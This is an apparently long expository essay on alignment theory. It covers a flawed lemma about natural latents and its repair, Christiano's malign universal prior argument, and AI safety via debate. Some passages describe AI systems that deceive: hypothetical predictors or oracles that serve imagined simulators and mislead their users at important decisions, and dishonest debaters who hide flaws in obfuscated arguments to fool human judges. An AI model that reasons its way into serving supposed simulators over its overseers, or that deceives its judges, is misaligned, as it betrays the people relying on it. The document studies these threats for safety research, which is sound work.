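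The theorem also allows for small errors. The remaining uncertainty about the second variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

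Suppose that Bob's latent variable mediates, meaning that it explains everything the two batches have in common. If Alice's is a natural latent, the theorem implies that Bob's determines hers, so a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only a natural latent guarantees this. Bob could use either entire batch as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates, so Alice can be sure that his variable determines hers only if each batch determines hers on its own.

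### A stronger claim

The natural latents in this theorem are deterministic, because the observations fix their value. Wentworth and Lorell had also worked with a looser kind, which they call stochastic. A commenter under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates the stochastic kind with a cold room where your mirror may fog up and you may get goose pimples. Suppose both happen at about the same temperature. Once you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin gives you almost no more information about the temperature, and vice versa. But you can't determine the exact temperature from either, so the temperature is only a stochastic natural latent. Whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror is a deterministic one.

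Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give a much cleaner guarantee of translation. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of similar size. The claim is easy to prove when the errors are zero. In August they announced their own proof for the approximate case and closed the bounty. They expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward".

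The proof relied on a lemma that they had published separately as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In the cold room, resampling means forgetting the real temperature, looking only at the mirror, and drawing a random temperature that fits what you see. Because you used only the mirror, your skin gives you no further information about the new temperature. According to the lemma, if you started from your skin instead, the mirror would add almost no information about it. If both redundancy errors were at most ε before resampling, the error in this second case would be at most 9ε afterwards.

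### The proof and its flaw

Wentworth and Lorell measured errors with KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. It is the average of ln(P/Q), weighted by P. KL divergence is awkward in proofs because it isn't a distance. If P is close to Q and Q is close to R, P can still be far from R. Their proof got around this in three steps:

1. **Shrink the errors.** Replace the latent variable with one that usually takes a fixed, uninformative value and only occasionally equals the original. All the errors shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. A bound that holds for tiny errors must therefore hold for all errors.
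2. **Switch to a distance.** When P and Q are very close, their KL divergence is approximately 2 × Σ(√P − √Q)², which is twice the square of an ordinary straight-line distance.
3. **Apply geometry.** Start with a prediction of the temperature from the mirror alone. Move from there to a prediction from mirror and skin together, then to one from skin alone, and finally to a prediction of the resampled temperature from skin alone. On average, each move covers a distance of at most d, so the whole trip covers at most 3d. Squaring the 3 gives the 9 in the lemma.

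Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in how the proof combines its first two steps. The approximation in the second step drops a third-order term, which is negligible only if the difference between P and Q is small compared with P. As the errors shrink, the difference and P shrink at the same rate, so the difference gets no smaller relative to P.

Their example has two outcomes. P gives the first outcome probability zp and Q gives it zq, where z is the shrinking factor. The neglected term contains ((√q − √p)/√p)³, which doesn't depend on z at all. The effect is easy to see with numbers:

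| P (first outcome) | Q (first outcome) | KL divergence | Approximation | Approximation too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 0.0259 | 0.0205 | 21% |
| 4% | 3.9% | 0.00001323 | 0.00001318 | 0.4% |
| 0.0004% | 0.0001% | 0.00000255 | 0.00000200 | 21% |

Moving Q toward P, as in the second row, makes the approximation accurate, but the proof shrank both P and Q, as in the third row, which doesn't help. The error can also be much larger than 21%. For a rare outcome, the true divergence is 2.2 times the approximation if the outcome is 100 times as likely under P as under Q, and 6.4 times if it is a million times as likely.

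Wentworth and Lorell first pointed out that the neglected term is multiplied by P, so it vanishes as z shrinks. But the divergence vanishes at the same rate, so the approximation's relative error doesn't shrink. They soon agreed that the approximation works only when Q/P is close to 1.

The lemma itself is also false, as an example with two fire alarms in a house shows. The kitchen alarm sounds with some tiny probability 2a. When it does, there is a 50% chance that the hall alarm sounds too, and the hall alarm never sounds alone. The latent variable is whether the hall alarm sounds. The hall alarm determines the latent variable, so one redundancy error is zero. The kitchen alarm leaves one bit of uncertainty about the latent variable when it sounds and none otherwise, so the other error is 2a bits.

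Now resample by looking only at the kitchen alarm. If it is silent, the new variable is "no", and if it sounds, a coin flip decides between "yes" and "no". Someone who hears only a silent hall alarm thinks that "yes" has a probability of about a/2, whereas someone who also hears the kitchen alarm knows that it is 1/2. The resulting error is about (a/2) × (log₂(1/a) + 0.44) bits. Dividing by the original 2a gives a ratio of

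(log₂(1/a) + 0.44)/4

The ratio is 5.1 when a is one in a million, 10.1 when it is one in a trillion, and 75 when it is 10⁻⁹⁰. It grows without limit, so replacing the 9 with a larger number can't save the lemma. (The lemma assumes that every combination of values is possible, but giving the missing combinations a negligible probability hardly changes the ratio.)

Resampling replaces a good latent variable with a bad one, but the larger claim still holds in this house because the hall alarm is already a deterministic natural latent with a total error of 2a bits.

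### How they found it

Gillen and Harwood write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they had planned to try for the bounty, but the announcement of the proof closed it just before they started. They decided to work through the proof instead and try to improve its bound. It took them about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to verify it.

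They noticed a counterexample before they found the faulty step. While they were checking how tight the bound was, their program returned distributions that violated it. One of them was "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a full day looking for a bug. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar violations in their own searches and had also attributed them to numerical error.

This was a natural mistake because nearly all the probability in these examples was on one outcome, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. In the house with two alarms, the ratio exceeds 9 only when a is below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The plot that Wentworth and Lorell published with the lemma also seemed to show errors comfortably within its bound. The largest error after resampling was about four times the sum of the original errors, or eight times the larger one if the two are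 equal, and they blamed the noise in the plot on an optimizer that sometimes failed.

Gillen and Harwood settled the matter by switching to sympy, a symbolic mathematics program that can calculate to any precision. The violation remained, with a ratio above 10. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their examples until the ratio went to infinity. They also found that sympy sometimes lost precision without warning, so they moved to different software.

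This is a derivation error. The lemma stood for less than two months, while the gap in OAEP went unnoticed for six years. Gillen and Harwood were checking each step because they wanted to improve the result, and they could test its conclusion on a computer.

### The reaction and the first repair

Wentworth and Lorell thanked the pair and posted a series of updates under the lemma. In the third, they gave a probability above 80% that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" for a fairly large part of their theory. They also added a correction to the online version of *Natural Latents*. Its introduction had cited the stochastic-to-deterministic result to justify focusing on deterministic latents without loss of generality. The paper's own theorems don't use resampling, so they were unaffected.

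They then tried publicly to save the result in several ways. One was a general conjecture about how errors add up when several conditions are imposed in turn. Lorell refuted the most general version numerically, but they proved a version for the two redundancy conditions with help from a language model.

On October 31, 2025, about two weeks after learning of the flaw, Lorell published a replacement lemma that uses a different measure of error. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their average instead of with each other:

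JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Its square root is a true distance, so the geometric step works without shrinking or approximation. If the original redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂, resampling makes one zero and leaves the other at no more than (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both errors equal ε, this bound is again 9ε. The lemma also covers mediation, and in its simplest form, no error after resampling is more than 5 times the sum of the three original errors.

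A reader who remembered the previous episode had an AI write a program to search for counterexamples to the replacement lemma, and the program found none. But the program raised any probability below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value, so it would have missed even the two-alarm counterexample to the original lemma. The reason to believe the replacement is therefore its short proof rather than the search.

The repair uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the paper's guarantee of translation uses KL divergence, and a small Jensen-Shannon error doesn't ensure a small KL error. Lorell wasn't sure whether they should switch everything to the new measure.

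### The theorem without the lemma

In January 2026 Gillen and Harwood still thought the original claim, with KL divergence, was true. They gave three reasons: it holds when the errors are zero, it seemed to hold for Jensen-Shannon divergence, and they had failed to find a counterexample. In their searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. But they had searched only variables with two or three possible values, and numerical searches had also seemed to support the false lemma.

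They tried to prove the claim with trivial latent variables. A constant is always redundant, and its only error is the information the two observations share. A copy of one observation always mediates, and its only error is the uncertainty the other observation leaves about it. For simple distributions, one of these is usually close to the best deterministic latent. A commenter showed that this approach can't work in general. In the commenter's example, two random strings of 2k bits have the same first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, but the constant and both copies each have an error of k bits.

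Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two. Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a Lean proof that, for any two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. He produced the proof over about a month with the help of AI models. The August 2025 announcement now opens with a link to it.

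There is good evidence that the formal statement is the one Lorell meant to prove. Another researcher had already formalized the conjecture by hand, without seeing Lorell's version, and with a little extra code the proof worked for that formalization too.

Readers have since used AI to lower the constant to 96, to show that it can't be below 1.948, and to extend the result to more than two observations. A constant of 96 is still too large for many practical purposes. If both observations are yes-or-no variables, either a constant latent or a copy of one observation always has an error of at most half a bit. The theorem improves on that bound only if the stochastic latent's total error is below 0.5/96, or about 0.005 bits.

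A stricter version of the claim, which requires the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. Suppose one observation is a fair coin flip and the other is a noisy copy of it. A stochastic latent that reveals the coin 1% of the time and is blank otherwise mediates slightly better than a constant. A deterministic latent can mediate better than a constant only if it depends on the observations, and then its redundancy error is at least 100 times the stochastic latent's.

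The statement turned out to be true although its first proof failed, as happened with the four-color theorem. The new proof doesn't yet explain much, and Lorell calls finding a simpler one a priority.

### How much the theorems say about shared concepts

The two best-known critiques of the program date from 2023, so they concern Wentworth's earlier theorems. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shared Wentworth's hope of finding concepts that any intelligent system would use. His model was energy in a gas, where anyone who can't simulate every particle has to predict a particle's distant future from the gas's average energy, and being somewhat smarter doesn't help. He hoped that concepts such as "window" might work similarly.

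But Soares found that one of Wentworth's main theorems held only for infinitely many variables and had no useful finite version, while the world contains only finitely many windows. Another theorem assumed that a short summary of the evidence exists, which Soares thought was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. Soares was alleging an interpretation error, because he thought Wentworth's claims in English went well beyond the theorems. He didn't doubt that the theorems themselves were true.

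Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner also objected to the reliance on infinite limits and the lack of experiments. Wentworth accepted much of their critique. He replied that he was trying to find the right definitions quickly, and that fully formalizing an argument too early can lock in the wrong ones. He later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

*Natural Latents* largely answers Chan, Lang and Jenner's complaint about infinity, since its theorems cover two observations and allow for errors. Two of their other objections still apply.

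The first objection is that information theory doesn't account for how hard information is to use. Suppose Bob stores the die's bias after scrambling it with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. His latent variable still determines Alice's, so the theorem holds, but she can't unscramble it. Wentworth agreed with this objection and said it had become his main focus.

The results also depend on how one divides the world into variables. Imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are their positions, each one reveals the side, so the side is redundant. A physicist could equally well use their center of mass and the distance between them. The distance may not reveal the side, in which case the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth answered that the universe has a preferred division, into regions of space and time. Chan, Lang and Jenner doubted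 that this would rule out every other description a physicist might reasonably use. The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations.

The paper also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, which people and a much more capable AI might not do. It doesn't show that natural latents exist for the concepts people care about. Wentworth and Lorell offer other evidence that minds converge. For example, babies need only a few examples to learn a word, and different neural networks have similar internal representations. Soares suspected that once the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which ones it uses.

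## The malign universal prior: an argument that has never become a theorem

Gillen and Harwood could refute the resampling lemma within two months because it contained a numerical claim that a computer could test. Since 2016, alignment researchers have debated another argument about an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but nobody has stated it precisely enough to prove or refute. The argument is that a prediction method that is, in one sense, as good as possible could still make "malign" predictions, because some of its hypotheses contain intelligent beings who would try to manipulate whoever relies on it.

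### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed the method, now called Solomonoff induction, in the 1960s. To predict the next bit (0 or 1) of a sequence, it considers every computer program whose output starts with the bits seen so far. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability of a string x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output starts with x

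This distribution, M, is the universal prior. After data x, the predicted probability of a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and a program drops out as soon as its output disagrees with the data. Suppose only two programs still fit, a 10-bit program that outputs a 1 next and a 12-bit program that outputs a 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 80%.

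The main theorem limits the method's total error. A predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of one bit. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof. If the true source has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the source gives it. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the source's by at most −log₂ w, however long the sequence. If the source is a single 700-bit program, the limit is 700 bits. Each time the method favors the wrong bit, its loss grows by at least one bit, so it makes at most 700 wrong predictions.

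No computer can run this method. Sterkenburg adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Program lengths also depend on the programming language or, strictly, on the universal machine that runs the programs. Switching between any two machines changes lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number depends on the pair and has no upper limit. Neth (2022) concludes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the method doesn't supply a universal prior that could serve as a foundation for science or AI.

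### From short programs to manipulation

Paul Christiano, who later worked on heuristic arguments with Neyman and Xu, set out the case for malignity in a 2016 blog post. Its steps differ a good deal in how well anyone can support them:

1. A program's weight depends only on its length, not its running time. A short program that simulates a whole universe for trillions of years therefore has a large weight. *Proved, directly from the definition.*
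2. In some of these universes, intelligent life evolves and spreads. *Calculable in principle, by running the programs and looking.*
3. Some inhabitants discover that a short program describes their universe. They realize that people elsewhere may use the universal prior to make important decisions, and they want to influence those decisions. *Judgment.*
4. They work out which data those people are seeing, guess how a program might read bits out of their own universe, and write a copy of the data there. *Judgment.*
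5. Programs that read the copy have more total weight than honest programs, which simulate the people's universe and read from their actual sensor. *Calculable in principle, in the loose sense that both weights are definite numbers.*
6. The inhabitants predict accurately until an important decision, then output a false prediction that serves their own goals. *Judgment.*

The theorem about total error doesn't rule this out. If the honest program is 700 bits long, the method may make up to 700 wrong predictions, and the theorem doesn't limit when it makes them. The method discards the malign program once the data contradict it, but by then the people may have acted on a wrong prediction.

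Whether the argument works depends heavily on program lengths. Here is an invented example:

| Bits needed for | Honest program | Malign program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting conditions | 400 | 350 |
| Where to read the output | 300 | 130 |
| Inhabitants choosing this data to copy | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 680 |

The malign program is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, so it has 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight and almost completely determines the prediction. If a better estimate added 40 bits, or 6%, to the malign program's length, the honest program would have about a million times the weight instead.

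Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains why the shortest description of our data might go through another universe. He imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type nearly every character ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to use one command that runs ordinary Python. Describing a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours could be a similar shortcut.

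Xu also estimates the lengths of some descriptions. For the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that can produce very complicated patterns, he estimates about 4 bytes for the rules in the most convenient language, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for instructions for reading the output. Allowing for error, he thinks it takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe a universe with suitable inhabitants, and at least a million to describe the situation of someone who uses the universal prior for an important decision.

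The 8 bytes are a guess, because nobody has seen intelligent life evolve from an 8-by-8 pattern. The gap between a thousand bytes and a million is also less informative than it looks, because the malign program still has to reproduce all the data. The inhabitants can find that data by simulating other universes, but they also have to pick out this particular decision, which takes more bits. A 20-bit advantage is only 2.5 bytes, far too small to detect with estimates like these.

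Xu's other reason for expecting a malign advantage is that the inhabitants can be selective. They care only about people whose version of the prior favors their universe, a fraction he guesses is between one in a million and one in a billion, and perhaps only about the one in a thousand decisions that are important. Concentrating on these cases would save them 30 to 40 bits.

### Could the inhabitants control the output?

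The most detailed criticism is Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, which led to a long exchange with Christiano. Cohen pointed out that the inhabitants can't see what their program outputs. For every program that writes a 1 in some circumstance, an equally short one writes a 0 in the same circumstance, so the inhabitants can't know which of their actions produces which bit.

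Christiano answered that the inhabitants don't need to know. Suppose people have seen 0110 and the inhabitants want them to expect a 1 next. The inhabitants send 01101 as a series of high-energy photons, using one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A program that reads the frequencies as intended outputs 01101, while one that reads them the other way outputs 10010 and has already been ruled out because its first bit is wrong. The inhabitants can also try many channels at once.

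This is a good reply, and Cohen conceded that the inhabitants would not be wholly ignorant. He then gave rough estimates of the bits that each part of the story needs, with ranges for where his estimates might settle after an hour's thought:

| What has to happen | Estimate (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
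| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to mislead | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the malign program | 96 | |
| A rival program that selects important data directly, without inhabitants | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures the rival is 66 bits shorter, which gives it about 70 quintillion times the weight. Cohen later lowered the 40-bit estimate to 25, leaving a gap of 51 bits. Christiano thought the comparison favored the malign program by a wide margin, because a civilization could create a pattern that is easier to describe than "important data". Cohen's own ranges allow either outcome, since the low ends for the malign program add up to 47 bits and the high end for the rival is 100.

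Christiano was less sure about the inhabitants' motives. Nobody runs their program; people can at most reason about what it would output. The inhabitants' choice therefore causes nothing in the people's universe, and it matters only if the people correctly anticipate it. Beings who care only about effects they cause would have no reason to act. Christiano wrote that "the whole argument breaks down" if no civilization sees a reason to act in these circumstances.

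Even motivated civilizations might cancel out each other's efforts if, say, a hundred of them want different things. Xu replies that weight falls so fast with program length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. If none does, each civilization could act with a 1% chance and leave the decision to the others the rest of the time. Christiano estimates that this carries a penalty of only about 7 bits.

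Such plans require the civilizations to reason about each other and about a prior that none of them can compute. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that beings inside a program can't use the universal prior or simulate anyone else using it. A commenter replies that we can assume they would approximate it well, and revise the theory if every workable approximation turns out to favor fast programs. That is a reasonable way to start building a theory, but it adds another idealization to the argument.

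### Is the honest program shorter?

One objection is that a program that predicts well and then makes false predictions must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that the program doesn't have to specify the false predictions. It contains only the laws that produced its inhabitants, and they decide to lie.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes a better reason to doubt that the honest program wins. Most of our universe is empty space, dust and stars, so an honest program needs many bits to locate one sensor on one inhabited planet. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would look for such places anyway, so their program doesn't need most of those bits. A reasoner that assumed it was running on a computer somewhere in the universe would be less surprised to find itself attached to a sensor, but Solomonoff induction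 makes no such assumption.

Wyeth had been skeptical of Christiano's argument, and this point only partly changed his mind. The argument requires the simulators' universe to have simple laws and plenty of computing power. Life has to evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late date may take too many bits, and the inhabitants have to care about other universes. Wyeth couldn't tell which program would be shorter and guessed that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

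Limiting computing time may not remove the danger. Xu discusses the speed prior, which also penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time. With a base-2 logarithm, a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps loses 100 bits. But a program that simply simulates our universe is extremely slow too. One commenter under Wyeth's post pointed out that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. The program given the most weight might then be a learned method of prediction with assumptions, or even goals, that nobody has examined.

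Another commenter defended a version of the universal prior that includes only programs below a fixed length and running time, because it has an error bound like the original's. The first commenter replied that a program with goals of its own could stay within the error bound and wait for the right moment to mislead, and offered "maybe" $400 for an explanation of why the bound excludes such programs. The reply is sound, because a limit of 700 mistakes still allows one of them to be disastrous.

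### Versions without Solomonoff induction

In a review of Xu's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the threat applies to any AI that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to explain, and can reason about what other universes probably contain. She thinks it has little to do with Solomonoff induction. She illustrates the argument with a story about a being that wizards summon to save their world. The being asks why it is the summoned one and not a milkmaid, decides the best explanation is that it is being simulated by someone interested in its decisions, and starts serving the simulators instead of the wizards. Kosoy left the formal analysis for future work.

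David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise relies mainly on simulation. In his example, humanity asks an honest oracle whether its president will later approve of going to war with aliens. The oracle concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations that take little compute to run, and that their creators will make the president regret the war, so it answers no.

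Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is asking for a probability when decisions depend on expected value. Suppose the oracle gives a 99.9% chance to being in a simulation, but the decision affects a million times as much if the war is real. Weighted by probability, the real case counts for 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, against about 1 for the simulated case. People should therefore act as if the war were real, even if they accept the oracle's probabilities.

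His version is easier to follow, but it is no longer tied to any calculation. It depends on how many simulations exist, who runs them and what they want, and no one can measure any of these. Kosoy's and Matolcsi's arguments also support each other less than they might seem to, because both rely on the same simulation hypothesis.

The argument's link to trained neural networks is weaker still. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that fitting a network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, so networks generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse, which he considers an alignment problem. His claim could be true even if there are no beings in other universes. A network of ordinary size can't simulate a universe, so the malign argument would have to take Kosoy's form, in which the system reasons its way to the simulation hypothesis.

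A preference for short programs also doesn't make a network much like Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg argues that the method's guarantee comes from giving every possible source some weight, and that it isn't clear what the preference for simplicity adds. Any version a computer can run lacks the full guarantee.

### What a theorem would have to state

Either side would need a definition of "malign". A commenter under Wyeth's post proposed calling a simulator malign toward an agent if, given the agent's observations, the universe in which the simulator fakes them is more probable than the real one. The commenter also needed an account of what would happen if the agent reached a different conclusion, in order to explain when a simulator would bother faking observations, and admitted that nobody has formalized this.

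A theorem would also have to specify the data and the decision. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a possible case, in which people use the method to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. A proof of malignity could then show that programs that match the data so far but get this prediction wrong have more than half the weight, while a refutation could show that their weight is always small.

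The choice of universal machine is another difficulty. Someone could design a machine on which a malign program is one bit long, or one on which an honest program is, so a theorem about a specially chosen machine wouldn't settle the question. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves a theorem of this kind about AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that plans using a universal prior. It shows that AIXI can take the same action forever on a perversely chosen machine. Prediction alone is more robust, since Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds even on terrible machines, as Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, but the malign argument is about what happens before then.

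A proof of malignity would also need an upper bound on the weight of the honest programs, and a refutation would need one on the weight of the malign programs. Running programs for longer can establish lower bounds on a group's weight, but no general procedure can establish upper bounds, because such a procedure would make M computable. Somebody might still find an upper bound for a special case.

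The closest attempt to formalize the argument is Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Using earlier results, they show that when an adversary chooses the actions, the agent may never become confident in a very easy pattern, in which each observation copies the action before it. A small correction that makes the predicted probabilities add up to one removes the failure.

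Those theorems don't involve simulators, so they don't bear directly on Christiano's argument. But they illustrate how unreliable intuition is in this area, since few people would guess that the universal prior could fail to learn copying, or that rescaling its probabilities would fix this. Wyeth distinguishes his papers, whose main claims he hopes to stand by in ten years, from his forum posts, which often lead him to change his mind. Nearly all of the debate about malign priors has been in forum posts. None of the titles Wyeth posted between July 2025 and August 2026 indicates a proof or a refutation.

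### Ten years without a refutation

The argument's long survival is weak evidence for it. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts with about 250 comments in total. It omits important contributions such as Christiano's original post and Cohen's response, but the literature is still small. As with ETH, survival means little if critics were unlikely to find a fatal flaw. For example, if they had a 10% chance of finding one that existed, survival should raise confidence in the argument from 50% to only 53%.

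Even 10% may be too high, because it is hard to say what a fatal flaw would look like. When a critic finds a problem with one output channel, a defender can suggest another, and can close most gaps in the argument by allowing a few extra bits. Nobody has refuted the opposite claim either, that honest programs dominate the universal prior, so ten years without a refutation supports both claims.

People deciding whether to trust a powerful AI's predictions don't need to settle whether the universal prior is malign. Matolcsi expects that the question won't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term, and says there are more prosaic reasons why honest oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on. Those reasons would hold even if someone proved the prior benign.

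## AI safety via debate: a complexity-theory result tested on people and models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors by training two of them to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one said the most useful true things. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. After training, people can ask a system for its answer without holding a debate. Unlike the malign prior argument, the proposal came with a theorem from the start, and researchers have since tested it on people and language models.

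The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether Bob is right about passports, rather than compare every destination.

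### What a weak judge can decide

To estimate how much a judge could learn this way, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one adviser gives it a solution to check, this judge can verify "yes" answers to any problem in the class NP. In 3-SAT, for example, the adviser supplies an assignment and the judge checks each condition. If two opponents play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and theorists believe it is much larger. One problem in PSPACE is determining who wins a board game with a limited number of moves under perfect play. The judge can find the answer by watching two perfect players instead of searching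 every possible game.

Counting primes shows how a debate can descend to one checkable claim. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong number. They repeat this until a single number is left:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
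|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to pick. For the numbers up to a trillion, the debate would take 40 rounds instead of four, and the judge would still test only one number.

A single adviser can do better than NP if the judge asks unpredictable questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such questioning also covers all of PSPACE. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that his theorem fails when the computation relies on a black box, such as human judgment, that nobody can write down as mathematics. Having two advisers compete avoids this problem.

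The step from the PSPACE theorem to real debates requires three assumptions:

- Both debaters play optimally, however much computation that takes.
- The judge is right about the small claim at the end.
- An honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong can find the part that is wrong. A debater with unlimited computation can always do this by checking every part.

Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not present the theorem as a proof that debate works. They wrote that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question.

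### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (2020) describes how Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They accepted only judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters evaded questions and changed what they claimed to have meant, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules. For example, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate had to explain what an ambiguous statement meant. But they found no fix for "obfuscated arguments", long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

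Building such an argument doesn't require knowing where the flaw is. A version of their example from logic uses the arrow ⇒ for "implies", where an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. To defend a claim Y, a debater picks an unrelated statement Z that nobody can settle, such as "the number of grains of sand on this beach is even", and defends two claims instead:

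1. Z ⇒ Y
2. (Z ⇒ Y) ⇒ Y

Together they imply Y. If Y is true, both are true. If Y is false, exactly one is false, but which one depends on the sand. The debater can split each of these claims in the same way with a new Z. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and if Y is false, only one of them is false. An honest opponent may be certain that Y is false and still have only a one in 1,024 chance of picking the false claim.

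Claims about grains of sand would not impress a judge, but in the physics debates the dishonest side used claims that sounded relevant and had about a 50% chance of being true if its answer was wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones are long too. Two honest arguments that the researchers had worked out less than halfway contained about 30 claims each. Whether an argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees something complicated that one debater says is sound and the other says has a flaw somewhere. The honest argument always passes spot checks, and the dishonest one almost always does.

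Barnes and Christiano's study was exploratory. They give no accuracy figures and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, but their examples show that the third assumption can fail. This is an application error, because real debaters don't have the unlimited computation that the theorem assumes. Nobody had expected them to, and Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, but the hope was that skilled debaters would know where to look for flaws. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can run only polynomial-time computations, people can trust only conclusions whose whole argument the debaters could write out and check.

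### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 repair, works within that limit. In its simplest form, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a false step because every step is written down and easy to assess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and that the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Just as a security proof covers every efficient attacker, the guarantee covers every possible opponent, including one with unlimited computation.

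People don't always agree, so another theorem in the paper treats human judgment as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and leaves out a study, saying there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. With this protocol, the judge accepts a true conclusion at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

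This theorem assumes a limit on how sensitive the conclusion is to individual judgments. If the probability of a human "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point for every judgment, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K points. The number of human judgments required grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the paper, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A tighter analysis might lower that figure a great deal, but as it stands the theorem doesn't describe a practical procedure.

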